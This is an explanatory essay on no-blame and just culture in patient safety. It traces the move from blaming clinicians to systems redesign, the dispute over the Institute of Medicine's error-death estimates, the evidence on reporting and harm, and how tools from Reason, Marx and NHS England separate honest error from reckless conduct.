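# No-blame safety culture and individual accountability in patient safety

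## How medicine moved from blaming clinicians to redesigning systems

Patient safety is the branch of healthcare that tries to prevent injuries caused by treatment, such as a drug overdose, an operation on the wrong leg or an infection from unwashed hands. Since about 2000, much of the field has worked towards a no-blame culture, in which organisations don't punish individuals for errors, so that staff report them and the organisation can fix their causes. This policy draws on systems thinking, which explains harm by the design of work, equipment, staffing and organisation rather than by one person's carelessness. From about 2009, healthcare partly reversed the policy by adding ways to hold persistent rule-breakers, managers and hospitals to account. Software companies, including some that build AI, take a similar no-blame approach to reviewing their own failures.

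### The older practice

Hospitals that discovered an error used to look for the person who had made it, and retraining, dismissal or a lawsuit followed. In *Error in Medicine* (1994), Leape, a physician at the Harvard School of Public Health, called the underlying belief the perfectibility model. It held that doctors and nurses would make no mistakes if hospitals trained and motivated them properly. Leape traced the model to medical school, where students learned to see an error as a failure of character. Holding doctors responsible for everything that happens to a patient means holding them responsible for every error. Leape thought this absurd, because no doctor controls everything that happens to a patient.

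Blaming clinicians gave them good reasons to keep quiet about mistakes. A doctor who admitted one could expect closer surveillance, a reputation for incompetence and perhaps a malpractice suit. Nurses and doctors saw incident reports as a means of punishment and often did not file them. According to the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), staff in five units of one hospital in 1993 filed a report or called the pharmacy hotline for only three of 54 patients injured by a drug. The report also cites a larger study of 36,653 patients, in which researchers found 731 drug injuries, of which doctors, pharmacists and nurses had reported 92. Fear cannot explain all of this underreporting, since staff may not have recognised some of the injuries, and some involved no error. But a hospital that learns of so few injuries cannot tell which ones keep happening.

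Aviation had faced the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration noticed that pilots seldom reported errors if doing so led to discipline, and in 1975 it set up a confidential reporting system that did not punish anyone who promptly reported a dangerous situation. According to Leape, reporting rose dramatically.

### What medicine borrowed from psychology and engineering

Leape took most of the theory from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who had studied industrial disasters. Reason later restated it for doctors in *Human error* (2000), published in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the equipment: a slip, a lapse of memory, a mistaken plan or a breach of procedure. Its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness that earlier decisions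 have built into an organisation, and it causes harm only when it combines with other events. Examples include understaffing, an alarm that nobody trusts and a procedure that nobody can follow. Designers, managers and writers of procedures create latent conditions, and their decisions need not have been mistaken.

Reason's Swiss cheese model describes how the two combine. A hazardous activity has several layers of defence, some engineered, some human and some procedural. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes open, close and move. A hole in one layer normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all.

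Latent conditions such as short staffing matter so much because they can make several checks fail at once. Suppose three successive checks each miss one error in ten. If the misses are independent, one error in a thousand gets through. If a short-staffed shift leaves all three checkers hurried, they are more likely to miss the same errors, and many more get through even though the checkers are as skilled as before.

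Leape's example was a nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient. In the older view, the cause is simply that the nurse did not check the patient's identity. The hospital urges the nurse to double-check in future, or provides training in how to do so, and closes the case. Somebody may remark that the nurse had an unusually heavy caseload that day, but nobody examines how the ward assigns work.

In the systems view, the same event began before the nurse's error. The active failure was a slip. The nurse meant to treat the right patient but made a mistake in a largely automatic task while attending to something else. Telling the nurse to pay more attention therefore relies on the attention that had already failed. Two latent conditions lay behind the slip: a workload that keeps one nurse busy with several patients through repeated interruptions, and a dispensing system in which safety depends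 on one person's inspection at the bedside. Leape suggested bar codes like those used at supermarket checkouts. A scanner that compares the drug with the patient works even when the nurse is tired, and it protects later patients from the same slip by other nurses, which retraining one person does not do.

Neither Leape nor Reason thought that this covered every case. Leape wrote that hospitals also needed ways to identify and correct impaired or incompetent doctors, because good design would not make them safe. Reason thought staff would report errors only where they shared an understanding of which acts deserved blame, known as a just culture. He thought such acts were rare, and cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, though that figure does not measure lapses in hospitals.

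The best medical evidence at the time came from anaesthesia. According to the Institute of Medicine, deaths fell from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000 in the late 1990s, as the specialty adopted better monitoring and practice guidelines. Leape used a lower baseline of one death per 10,000 to 20,000, which makes the fall smaller but still more than tenfold. Because several changes happened together, the figures cannot show which ones reduced deaths. They also support redesign without providing much evidence about punishment, since a hospital can install better monitors and still discipline staff.

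### The Institute of Medicine report

The idea reached the public through the Institute of Medicine, a private nonprofit that advises on American health policy. It released *To Err Is Human* on 29 November 1999, earlier than planned, because the report had leaked and a television network was about to run the story. The report's message was that medicine did not have a "bad apple" problem. The Institute gave the example of hospitals that stocked wards with full-strength drugs that are toxic unless diluted, which created the conditions for deadly mistakes. *An Overview of To Err is Human* recounts that much of the press still looked for culprits.

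The press focused on the report's estimate that between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans died in hospital each year because of medical errors. The committee calculated this figure from two earlier studies, in which reviewers read samples of hospital records and looked for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. It applied the rates from those studies to the 33.6 million admissions to US hospitals in 1997.

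| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the sample | over 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events that reviewers judged preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Product of these rates and 33.6 million | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |
| Figure in the report | 98,000 | 44,000 |

Applying the three New York rates in turn gives about 1.24 million adverse events a year, about 169,000 deaths among them, and about 98,000 preventable deaths, which matches the published figure. The same steps for Colorado and Utah give about 34,000 preventable deaths, 10,000 fewer than the published figure. The calculation assumes that fatal injuries are preventable as often as injuries in general. To reach 44,000, about 68% of the fatal injuries would have to be preventable. The committee may have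 had such a figure, but it is not among the rates in its chapter. *How many deaths are due to medical error* (2000), a review of the studies behind the report, found the method for the lower figure unknown and could not confirm either number from the published literature.

### The dispute over the figures

That review accepted the rates of adverse events but questioned the estimates of preventability, which rest on reviewers' opinions that nobody had formally tested for reliability. Such opinions can change the total substantially. Leape's 1994 paper attributed 69% of the injuries in the New York study to error, whereas the Institute of Medicine used 58%. Using 69% raises the upper estimate to about 117,000.

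A second objection was that many of the patients would have died anyway. In the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) in July 2000, Clement McDonald and two colleagues argued that the New York investigators should have calculated excess mortality, the deaths beyond those expected in patients who were already so ill. For comparison, McDonald's group used the death rate among all the patients whose records had passed the study's first screening.

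Leape replied in the same issue with *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, arguing that this comparison group made no sense. The screening selected records with signs that something might already have gone wrong, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, rather than those of the sickest patients. Death was itself one of the signs, so the group's death rate was bound to be high. Leape also reported a second look at the deaths that reviewers had attributed to negligence. In 14% of them the patient was severely ill and the injury tipped the balance, and in 86% the error was a major factor in the death.

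Leape's reply is convincing on the comparison group but weaker on the 86% figure, which came from his own unpublished data. He was also not neutral, since he had helped run the New York study and sat on the committee that wrote the report. He conceded that reviewers who know a patient died are more likely to see an error, which raises the count. Other gaps lower it, because records leave out many errors and neither study measured harm from the growing number of operations outside hospitals.

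For a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, reviewers read the records of 111 patients who had died at seven hospitals of the Veterans Administration, the US health service for former soldiers. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths. When Hayward and Hofer asked how many of the patients would have lived for any length of time in good condition, the share dropped to about 0.5%, and newspapers calculated a new national total of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths. A critique in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) called it indefensible to discount an error because the patient was dying.

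The two camps were largely counting different things. The record reviews reasonably support an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in which an error played some part. Fewer of those patients, perhaps far fewer, would otherwise have gone home and lived for years, and none of these studies estimates that number well. The disagreement continued after the report, though the case for bar codes and diluted drugs does not depend on who is right. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2017) challenged a later claim that error is the third leading cause of death in the United States.

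### What the report asked for

The committee wanted errors to fall by at least half within five years. Several of its proposals fit the no-blame label well. It called for hospitals to set up non-punitive systems for reporting and analysing errors, and for Congress to prevent lawyers from obtaining the data that hospitals collected for safety work.

Other proposals from the Institute of Medicine do not fit a no-blame approach. The Institute wanted a nationwide mandatory system in which hospitals would report every adverse event that caused death or serious harm to state governments. It described such systems as a way to hold organisations accountable. Hospitals could be fined, the information might become public, and the Institute did not want legal protection to cover the most serious errors. Voluntary, confidential reporting of lesser errors and near misses would run separately because it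 had a different purpose. The Institute also wanted licensing bodies to re-examine doctors and nurses periodically and get better at finding unsafe ones, and it wanted chief executives and hospital boards to answer for safety. The committee said explicitly that the outside world should make errors costly to healthcare organisations and providers. It also wrote that people must be "held responsible for their actions", and accepted punishment for deliberate wrongdoing.

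The movement's slogan reflected little of this, partly for political reasons. In *Personal accountability in healthcare*, Wachter (2012) gives two reasons why the field adopted "no blame". It was mostly true, since most errors come from good people who are trying hard. It was also expedient, because American doctors associated "medical error" with malpractice suits, and nothing else seemed likely to get them involved. The fear of a backlash was real. Colleagues had warned Leape off the subject before the 1994 paper, and JAMA's editor, George Lundberg, got hate mail even though he had published it the week before Christmas in the hope that the press would miss it.

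Not blaming doctors made sense because safety programmes needed them to report errors, sit on committees and change their habits. But this approach left it somewhat unclear how to treat a clinician who knows a safety rule, could follow it and does not. *Five Years After to Err is Human*, a progress review, recorded the worry that an emphasis on systems would weaken doctors' accountability. It also reported that the public still mostly blamed bad doctors. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009), Wachter and Pronovost, two leaders of the safety movement, proposed penalties for clinicians who repeatedly ignore rules such as hand washing.

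### Blame, accountability and punishment

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing blame, responsibility and punishment, which the slogan "no blame" runs together. In *No Blame No Gain*, a paper in applied philosophy, Parker and Davies (2020) distinguish the first two. To blame someone is to judge that a bad outcome reflects a serious flaw in that person's motives or character. To hold someone responsible, or accountable, is to require the person to answer for what happened. In their view, that is fair when the person could have foreseen the harm and had enough control to avoid it. Both conditions come in degrees, so a senior doctor may have more to answer for than a junior one who made the same decision. To punish someone is to use authority to impose a sanction, such as a fine, suspension or dismissal.

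Explaining an error, being formally penalised for it and being blamed for it can each happen without the others. A nurse who gave a drug to the wrong patient can explain the error to investigators, apologise and help to redesign the drug round without anyone thinking the nurse careless. A regulator can fine a hospital without judging anyone's character. Colleagues can decide that the nurse is careless and show it, even if no manager has imposed a penalty. Leape regarded such disapproval as medicine's usual way of punishing, and a policy against formal sanctions does not remove it.

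Parker and Davies find two claims behind the no-blame culture. The first is that blame is unjust because flaws in the system led the clinician to err. They accept that this is often true but deny that it excuses people from answering for harm they could have foreseen and avoided. The second is that blame is unsafe because frightened people hide errors. If this is right, even clinicians who deserve blame should sometimes be spared it to protect later patients. The second claim depends on whether hospitals that punish less learn of more errors and injure fewer people, which philosophy cannot settle.

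## Whether less blame leads to more reporting and less harm

The safety argument for no-blame culture is that staff report more when they are less afraid, hospitals learn from the reports what to fix, and the fixes prevent injuries. The evidence that fear suppresses reporting is fairly good. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker, partly because hospitals act on few of the injuries they learn about, and partly because it is hard to measure whether patients are any safer.

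### Why a better ward can record more errors

Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She tested this on eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). For six months, trained investigators looked for errors through daily chart reviews and visits, and through confidential written reports. They counted errors that had injured a patient or could have, and the rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a questionnaire about how their units worked.

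Contrary to what Edmondson expected, units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Units that rated their own performance highly also had more detected errors.

Edmondson explained that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one ward makes 200 errors a year and reports a tenth of them, while another makes 120 and reports half. The first ward has 20 reports and the second has 60, so the second looks three times as dangerous even though it makes 40% fewer errors.

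Other results from the study fit this explanation. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also turned up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only eight units. If well-led units had been making more errors, the charts should have shown a stronger pattern. Drug injuries that involved no error were not related to leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units had patients at higher risk. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. A nurse who had made a mistake in one of the punitive units described being treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

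Eight units is a very small sample, though, and the questions most closely related to fear showed weaker correlations. Willingness to report correlated with detected errors at 0.55, and the belief that the unit would not hold a mistake against you correlated at 0.44, but neither result was statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that the data could not separate errors made from errors detected, so the idea that open units make fewer errors remained speculation.

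A rise in reports is good news only if errors have not risen too. To find out, a hospital needs a count of errors that does not depend on staff reporting them, such as one from a review of randomly chosen records. A hospital board that treats every rise in reports as a failure gives managers a reason to discourage reporting.

### How many staff still expect unfair treatment

Large surveys suggest that no-blame culture is only partly established. In England, the 2025 NHS Staff Survey covered 751,088 people at NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services (NHS, 2026). About 86% said their organisation encourages staff to report errors, near misses and incidents. Only 59% said it treats the staff involved fairly, compared with 58% in 2022.

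The other 41% include people who neither agreed nor disagreed, so not all of them expect punishment. About half of the staff invited did not respond, and their views may differ. Even so, the gap of 27 percentage points between the share of staff who are asked to report and the share who expect fair treatment is a serious problem for a policy that depends on trust.

American results are similar. The latest hospital report from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden, Fan and colleagues, 2024), covers surveys of 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. According to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary from AONL, an association of nurse leaders, 64% of answers were positive on whether hospitals treat staff fairly after mistakes, learn from errors and support those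 involved. More than 80% were positive about teamwork. Hospitals choose whether to submit their data, and AHRQ warns in its *SOPS Hospital Database* that they do not represent all US hospitals.

### Why hospitals miss injuries, and what they do about the rest

Fear is only one reason that injuries go unrecorded. For the July 2025 report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had reviewers look for injuries in patients' records. The patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, and had left hospital in October 2018. According to Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research firm, the inspector general asked hospitals about 266 of these injuries. The hospitals had failed to record 49% of them in any incident-reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had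 recorded another 16%.

Staff gave mostly mundane reasons for not reporting. For 46% of the unreported injuries, they had not considered the event to be harm, and for 18%, recording it was not standard practice. These answers may understate fear, because staff might hesitate to tell a federal inspector that they had been afraid. But even staff with no fear would not report an injury they regard as a normal complication.

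Hospitals also found many injuries without anyone having to admit a mistake. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, they caught 94 of the injuries, most often by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that in 2012 the inspector general put the share of missed injuries at 86%. The drop to 49% doesn't show that staff have become more willing to report, because the earlier study looked only at incident-reporting systems, while the new one also counted other kinds of surveillance.

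The argument for no-blame culture is weakest at the next step, in which hospitals are supposed to learn from the injuries they know about. Of the 48 captured injuries that the inspector general had enough information to follow up, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. If those 48 were typical, only about one in twelve of the original 266 injuries led to any change. Not every injury calls for a change, since reviewers judged only 43% of the injuries in these patients preventable. Some of the changes were of the kind Leape had criticised in 1994, such as training staff instead of redesigning the work.

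NHS staff see a similar weakness. In the NHS survey, 67% said their organisation acts on reports to stop the same thing happening again, and 61% said they hear about the changes. The first figure ranged from 55% at ambulance trusts to 76% at community trusts, which provide care such as district nursing. People who report an error and never hear the result have less reason to report the next one, even if their manager treats them kindly.

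### Whether patients suffer fewer injuries

To measure a trend, researchers need to apply one method to the same hospitals for several years. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues did this in *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010). They sampled 100 admissions per quarter from ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007. Nurses searched the records for warning signs called triggers, such as an order for an antidote. Two doctors then independently assessed each suspected injury.

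The hospitals' own nurses found 588 harms in 2,341 admissions, or about 25 per 100 admissions. The rate of harm fell by an estimated 1% a year, but the data were consistent with anything from a 6% annual fall to a 4% annual rise. Nurses from outside the hospitals found that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, but this result was not quite statistically significant.

Meeting the Institute of Medicine's target of halving errors in five years would have required a fall of about 13% a year. Harm as a whole clearly did not fall that fast, but preventable harm might have. The outside nurses' data are consistent with an annual fall in preventable harm of anywhere from zero to 15%, a range that includes both no improvement and the target rate. The hospitals' own nurses found no significant change in preventable harm.

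*The safety of inpatient health care* (Bates, Levine, Salmasian and colleagues, 2023) is newer but covers only one year, so it can't show a trend. It also used triggers, reviewing a random sample of 2018 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review reports that at least one adverse event occurred in 23.6% of the 2,809 admissions. Reviewers judged 22.7% of the 978 events preventable, and 6.8% of admissions involved a preventable one. Drugs were the most common cause, at 39% of events, followed by surgery and other procedures at 30%.

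National figures also show little change. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27% of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008 suffered harm, compared with 25% in October 2018. A 2025 review, *Poor quality care in healthcare settings*, puts the rate in high-income countries at 10% to 12% of hospital patients throughout 2015–2024. The review draws on separate studies with different methods, so it is weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

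Becker's Hospital Review's *25K hospital units show post-pandemic safety gains* describes a 2025 report from the American Hospital Association and Press Ganey, a company that runs hospital surveys. Across 25,652 units, rates of falls, pressure injuries and two kinds of catheter-related infection had declined since 2020. The pandemic disrupted hospitals that year, so using it as the baseline makes the improvement look larger. The report also associates a stronger safety culture with better experiences for patients and staff, but a well-run hospital might have both without one causing the other.

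None of these figures can simply be set beside those in the 1999 report.

| Patients | What reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | Injuries that prolonged the stay or left a disability at discharge | 3.7% of admissions |
| North Carolina, 2002–2007 | Harms of any severity found with triggers | 25 harms per 100 admissions |
| Massachusetts, 2018 | Adverse events, including minor ones, found with triggers | 23.6% of admissions, or 35 events per 100 admissions |

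The rates in the table differ mostly because the studies counted harm differently, so they don't show that American hospitals have become six times as dangerous since 1984. According to Fierce Healthcare, the New York study used narrower criteria. Reviewers who include minor injuries find far more events, but a smaller share of them are preventable (22.7% in Massachusetts, compared with 58% in New York). The two recent rows also use different units. Harms per 100 admissions will exceed the percentage of admissions with a harm, because some patients suffer several injuries.

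The choice of tool alone can greatly change the number of adverse events found. In *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events* (2025), researchers applied two versions of a record review to two groups of 100 patients with similar ages and lengths of stay. They found one adverse event with one version and 30 with the other.

The 1999 report's headline figure was also an estimate of deaths, and the newer samples are too small to update it. Reviewers in Massachusetts judged one death preventable, far too few to support a national total. Even a perfect record of harm would not by itself show whether less blame reduces harm, because these studies did not compare hospitals that punish staff more with hospitals that punish them less.

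### The Mersey Care evaluation

A more direct test would be to change how an organisation treats its staff and observe the results. Mersey Care, an NHS trust in the Liverpool area that provides mental health and community services, made such a change in 2016 when it adopted restorative just culture. Under this approach, managers respond to an incident by asking who has been hurt, what they need and who should provide it, instead of how much the employee was to blame. The trust stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone affected, and removed judgemental language from its policies.

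Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, in *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), compared the trust before and after the change. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two divisions fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. The researchers estimated the financial benefit at £2.5 million a year, about 1% of the trust's costs.

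The evaluation had no comparison trust, so it cannot separate the policy's effects from those of other changes. Disciplinary action was unusually common at Mersey Care in 2014, and unusually high numbers tend to fall back whatever managers do. The trust was also taking part in a national programme to retain staff. The period of rising reports began before the policy did. Kaur and colleagues assumed that the true number of incidents had stayed about the same, which Edmondson could not establish in her own study, and so took the rise as a sign of trust. They did not measure whether patients suffered fewer injuries.

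The estimated savings are even less certain. After adjustment for inflation and acquisitions, the salary bill was £157 million in each of the two years before the change, £143 million in the following year and £154 million in the year after that. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from one year. The researchers then attributed half of the total savings to the new policy, but that share was an assumption.

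The five authors were not fully independent either. They include the trust's chief executive and workforce director. The researchers interviewed the holders of both posts, spoke mostly to managers, and did not interview frontline staff directly. Another author, Sidney Dekker, is a leading advocate of restorative just culture. NHS England (2021) described the trust as working with him on a study "highlighting the economic case" for the approach.

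Northumbria University, which runs courses on the method with Mersey Care, later reported that suspensions had fallen by 95% and disciplinary investigations by 85%, while the workforce more than doubled. This matters to staff who would otherwise have spent months at home under suspicion. But managers decide whom to suspend, so the fall in suspensions is mainly evidence that they followed the new policy.

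### Why people draw opposite lessons from slow progress

The campaign group Patient Safety Learning takes the flat NHS survey results as evidence that blame persists and that national leaders have done too little about it. On this view, healthcare has never properly tried no-blame culture, so persistent harm is not evidence that a no-blame culture fails.

Others see the same lack of progress as a failure of accountability. Peter Pronovost, who co-wrote the 2009 proposal for penalties, called the Massachusetts result "a serious, high rate of harm" in Healthcare Purchasing News' *New study shows alarming rates of inpatient harm* (2023). The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) wanted more pressure on hospitals rather than on individuals, and recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritise an existing requirement for hospitals to track harm and improve safety. The agency that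 runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the inspector general closed it as unimplemented in November 2025.

The survey results support Patient Safety Learning on one point, because a policy has not been fully tried when about two in five NHS staff do not recognise it in their own workplace. But less fear would not by itself make staff record an injury they regard as normal, or make a hospital investigate injuries it already knows about. Managers and boards are largely responsible for those failures, and they can still be punished for them even if nurses are not punished for their mistakes.

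## How just culture tools separate honest error from culpable conduct

A hospital that stops punishing honest errors still has to decide what to do about a surgeon who operates drunk, or a technician who forges a colleague's initials on a safety check. The usual answer is a just culture, a policy that excuses honest error but allows sanctions for reckless or deliberately harmful conduct. Managers apply it by working through a set of questions about what the person did and knew. The published sets of questions lead to largely the same judgments about sabotage and simple forgetfulness, but to different judgments about violations, which are deliberate departures from a known safety rule, usually without any intention to harm.

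### Reason's decision tree

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, drew up a decision tree for unsafe acts that had led to an accident or nearly done so. One accident may involve several such acts, so investigators take each separately through these questions:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its result? If so, the act is probably a crime, such as sabotage, and the organisation should not deal with it alone.
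2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, the act is highly culpable, though less so if the person took the drug for a medical condition.
3. Was the person knowingly breaking a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, intelligible, workable and correct, the act is a possible reckless violation. If not, the system induced the violation.
4. Could an equally competent and well-motivated colleague have made the same error in the same situation? If so, the error is probably blameless. If not, investigators look for gaps in the person's training, selection or experience. Without such a gap, the error may be negligent.
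5. If the error was blameless, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history does not make the latest error more culpable, but the person may need training or a different job.

Reason took the question about a similar colleague, known as the substitution test, from the aviation safety researcher Neil Johnston. Reason suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have done something similar. A person who fails the test is not necessarily culpable. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 rail crash at Clapham Junction in London, and a properly trained technician would not have worked that way. But this technician had largely taught himself, with little supervision, so Reason attributed the error to the system.

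Reason wanted severe sanctions for sabotage and for the dangerous use of alcohol or drugs, and regarded most other unsafe acts as blameless. He considered violations and possible negligence a grey area, for which he could only recommend careful judgement.

### Marx's three categories

In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, brought similar ideas to American hospital executives. He argued partly against basing discipline on how badly the patient fared. Parkland Hospital in Dallas had given nurses points for drug errors, based on the type of mistake, the drug, how the nurse gave it and the outcome. More than 55 points could lead to dismissal. The outcome added 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. So the worst mistake with the most dangerous drug scored only 22 if it did no harm, which meant a written warning, while the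 mildest mistake scored 74 if the patient died.

Marx also opposed punishing every deliberate breach of a rule. One US airline had found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation, and most of these violations were habits that staff did not realise were dangerous. If it had punished every violation, staff would have claimed to be following the procedure, and the airline would not have discovered the habits.

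Marx proposed judging people by the risks they knowingly took, and illustrated this with two blood transfusion cases. In the first, a phlebotomist labelled a patient's blood tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside so that she could turn off the lights that were annoying the patient. She also labelled another person's tube by mistake, and the patient had a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. In the second, a technologist who disliked her supervisor skipped a required second check and forged a colleague's initials. The correct blood went out and nobody was harmed. Marx considered the technologist reckless but not the phlebotomist, who had broken a rule without seeing a serious risk.

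Marx's 2001 paper used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. He later reduced them to three categories, which he explained in a 2007 interview on PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website (*In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*). Human error is inadvertent. At-risk behaviour is a choice that raises risk when the person does not see the risk or believes it is justified. Reckless behaviour is a choice to expose others to a serious risk that the person knows is unjustified.

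In *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, the American patient safety nonprofit ECRI advises managers to console people who make errors, coach those who take unwise shortcuts and discipline those who are reckless. Coaching means discussing the danger of the shortcut and why the person took it. Managers should also remove the reason for it, such as a scanner that often fails or praise for nurses who cut corners to work faster. UMMS, a hospital group in Maryland, has managers check for a system failure whichever of the three categories they choose.

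The three categories do not treat negligence separately. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable colleague would have noticed. In 2001, Marx had set out the arguments for and against punishing it. Punishment seems pointless because people cannot choose to avoid a risk they are unaware of, but the threat of punishment gives them an extra reason to check their work. Marx leaned towards letting negligent staff report safely, because aviation and other industries had reduced accidents with such policies. He cited no study that separated the effect of those policies from the effects of other changes.

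### The NHS guide and its replacement

NHS England's *A just culture guide*, published in 2018, turned Reason's tree into five tests. Managers first asked whether the person had meant to cause harm, and then whether illness or substance abuse had played a part. The third test, of foresight, asked whether there was an agreed protocol, whether it was workable and in routine use, and whether the person had knowingly departed from it. Managers went on to the substitution test, which also covered missed training and poor supervision, only if all three answers were yes. They considered mitigating circumstances last. A person with no excuse at any stage could face anything from extra training to suspension.

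NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) replaced the guide and has stricter conditions for use. A patient safety specialist and a member of the workforce team must use it together, and only after a review of the whole system has begun and has raised concerns about an individual. They now apply the substitution test first. They then consider whether a workable protocol applied, whether anything suggests recklessness, wilful neglect or an intention to harm, whether illness or substance use played a part, and whether there were mitigating circumstances.

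The new tool has no question about whether the person knowingly broke the protocol. Under the old guide, the process ended at the foresight test for a nurse who forgot a step, because the nurse had not knowingly broken the protocol. The new substitution test is whether colleagues "would have acted in the same way". Most colleagues would not have forgotten that step at that moment, although any of them might have on another day. A manager who reads the question literally can therefore take an honest slip to the end of the tool, where the options include disciplinary action. Reason's tree largely avoids this problem, because his question was whether a colleague could have made the same error. NHS England advises that action against an individual is rarely appropriate, but the order of the questions does not prevent such action.

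### One missed scan under three tools

In a hypothetical case, nurses on a ward must scan the patient's wristband and the drug before every dose. One nurse doesn't scan, and a patient gets a drug meant for the person in the next bed. The nurse is sober, healthy and fully trained, the scanner works, and the other nurses normally use it. The nurse may have forgotten because a relative interrupted, or may have recognised the patient and decided scanning was unnecessary. The table covers both versions, then changes one fact at a time in the version where the nurse chose not to scan.

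| What happened | Reason's tree | Marx's categories | NHS England's Being fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse forgot to scan | Blameless error | Human error: console | No individual action if colleagues "would have" done the same; otherwise training, supervision or discipline |
| The nurse chose not to scan | Possible reckless violation | At-risk behaviour: coach | Training, supervision or discipline |
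| ...and colleagues also skip scans for patients they know | Possible reckless violation | At-risk behaviour: coach | No individual action |
| ...and the scanner often fails | System-induced violation | At-risk behaviour: coach, and fix the scanner | No individual action |
| ...and the nurse knew that these two patients had nearly received each other's drugs that morning | Possible reckless violation | Reckless behaviour: discipline | Treat as recklessness, with possible referral to a regulator or the police |
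| ...and the nurse had been drinking | Substance abuse | Reckless behaviour: discipline | Treat as recklessness or substance use |
| ...and the patient died | No change | No change | No change |

The tools differ most when the whole ward skips scans. *Being fair* clears the nurse at the first question, because colleagues would have done the same. Marx would have the manager coach the nurse, and presumably everyone else on the ward. Reason's tree leads to a possible reckless violation, because it applies the substitution test mainly to people who did not knowingly break a rule. The manager must still decide whether the nurse took an unjustifiable risk. Depending on which tool the hospital uses, the nurse might face a disciplinary hearing or only a friendly conversation.

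The verdict also depends on what the nurse admits to knowing. A nurse who says "I forgot" will usually be judged less harshly than one who says "I didn't think it mattered", even though the second answer would be more useful to the hospital.

### Keeping learning reviews apart from discipline

Fair categories alone do not make people talk honestly. Marx suggested that if the phlebotomist had expected to be punished for breaking the procedure, she might have claimed to have followed it, and the hospital would not have known how the mix-up happened. To prevent this, a just culture also tries to separate the people who learn from incidents from those who discipline staff.

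The model was American aviation's confidential reporting system. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules, but NASA collects the reports. NASA's analysts have no power over pilots, and they remove names and destroy the original reports. Reason noted that reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. Reporting does not give pilots immunity for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

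In England, the separation between safety investigations and decisions about individual staff is weaker. Under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England introduced in 2022, each NHS trust plans which incidents to examine in depth and studies how staffing, equipment and the organisation of work contributed. NHS England excludes decisions about blame, avoidability and the management of individual staff from these investigations. Managers are meant to handle concerns about individuals separately, using the Being fair tool. But several of the tool's questions are about what the learning review found, so what a nurse frankly tells the reviewers may be used in a decision about the nurse's future. The framework also gives staff statements no special legal protection from coroners or courts.

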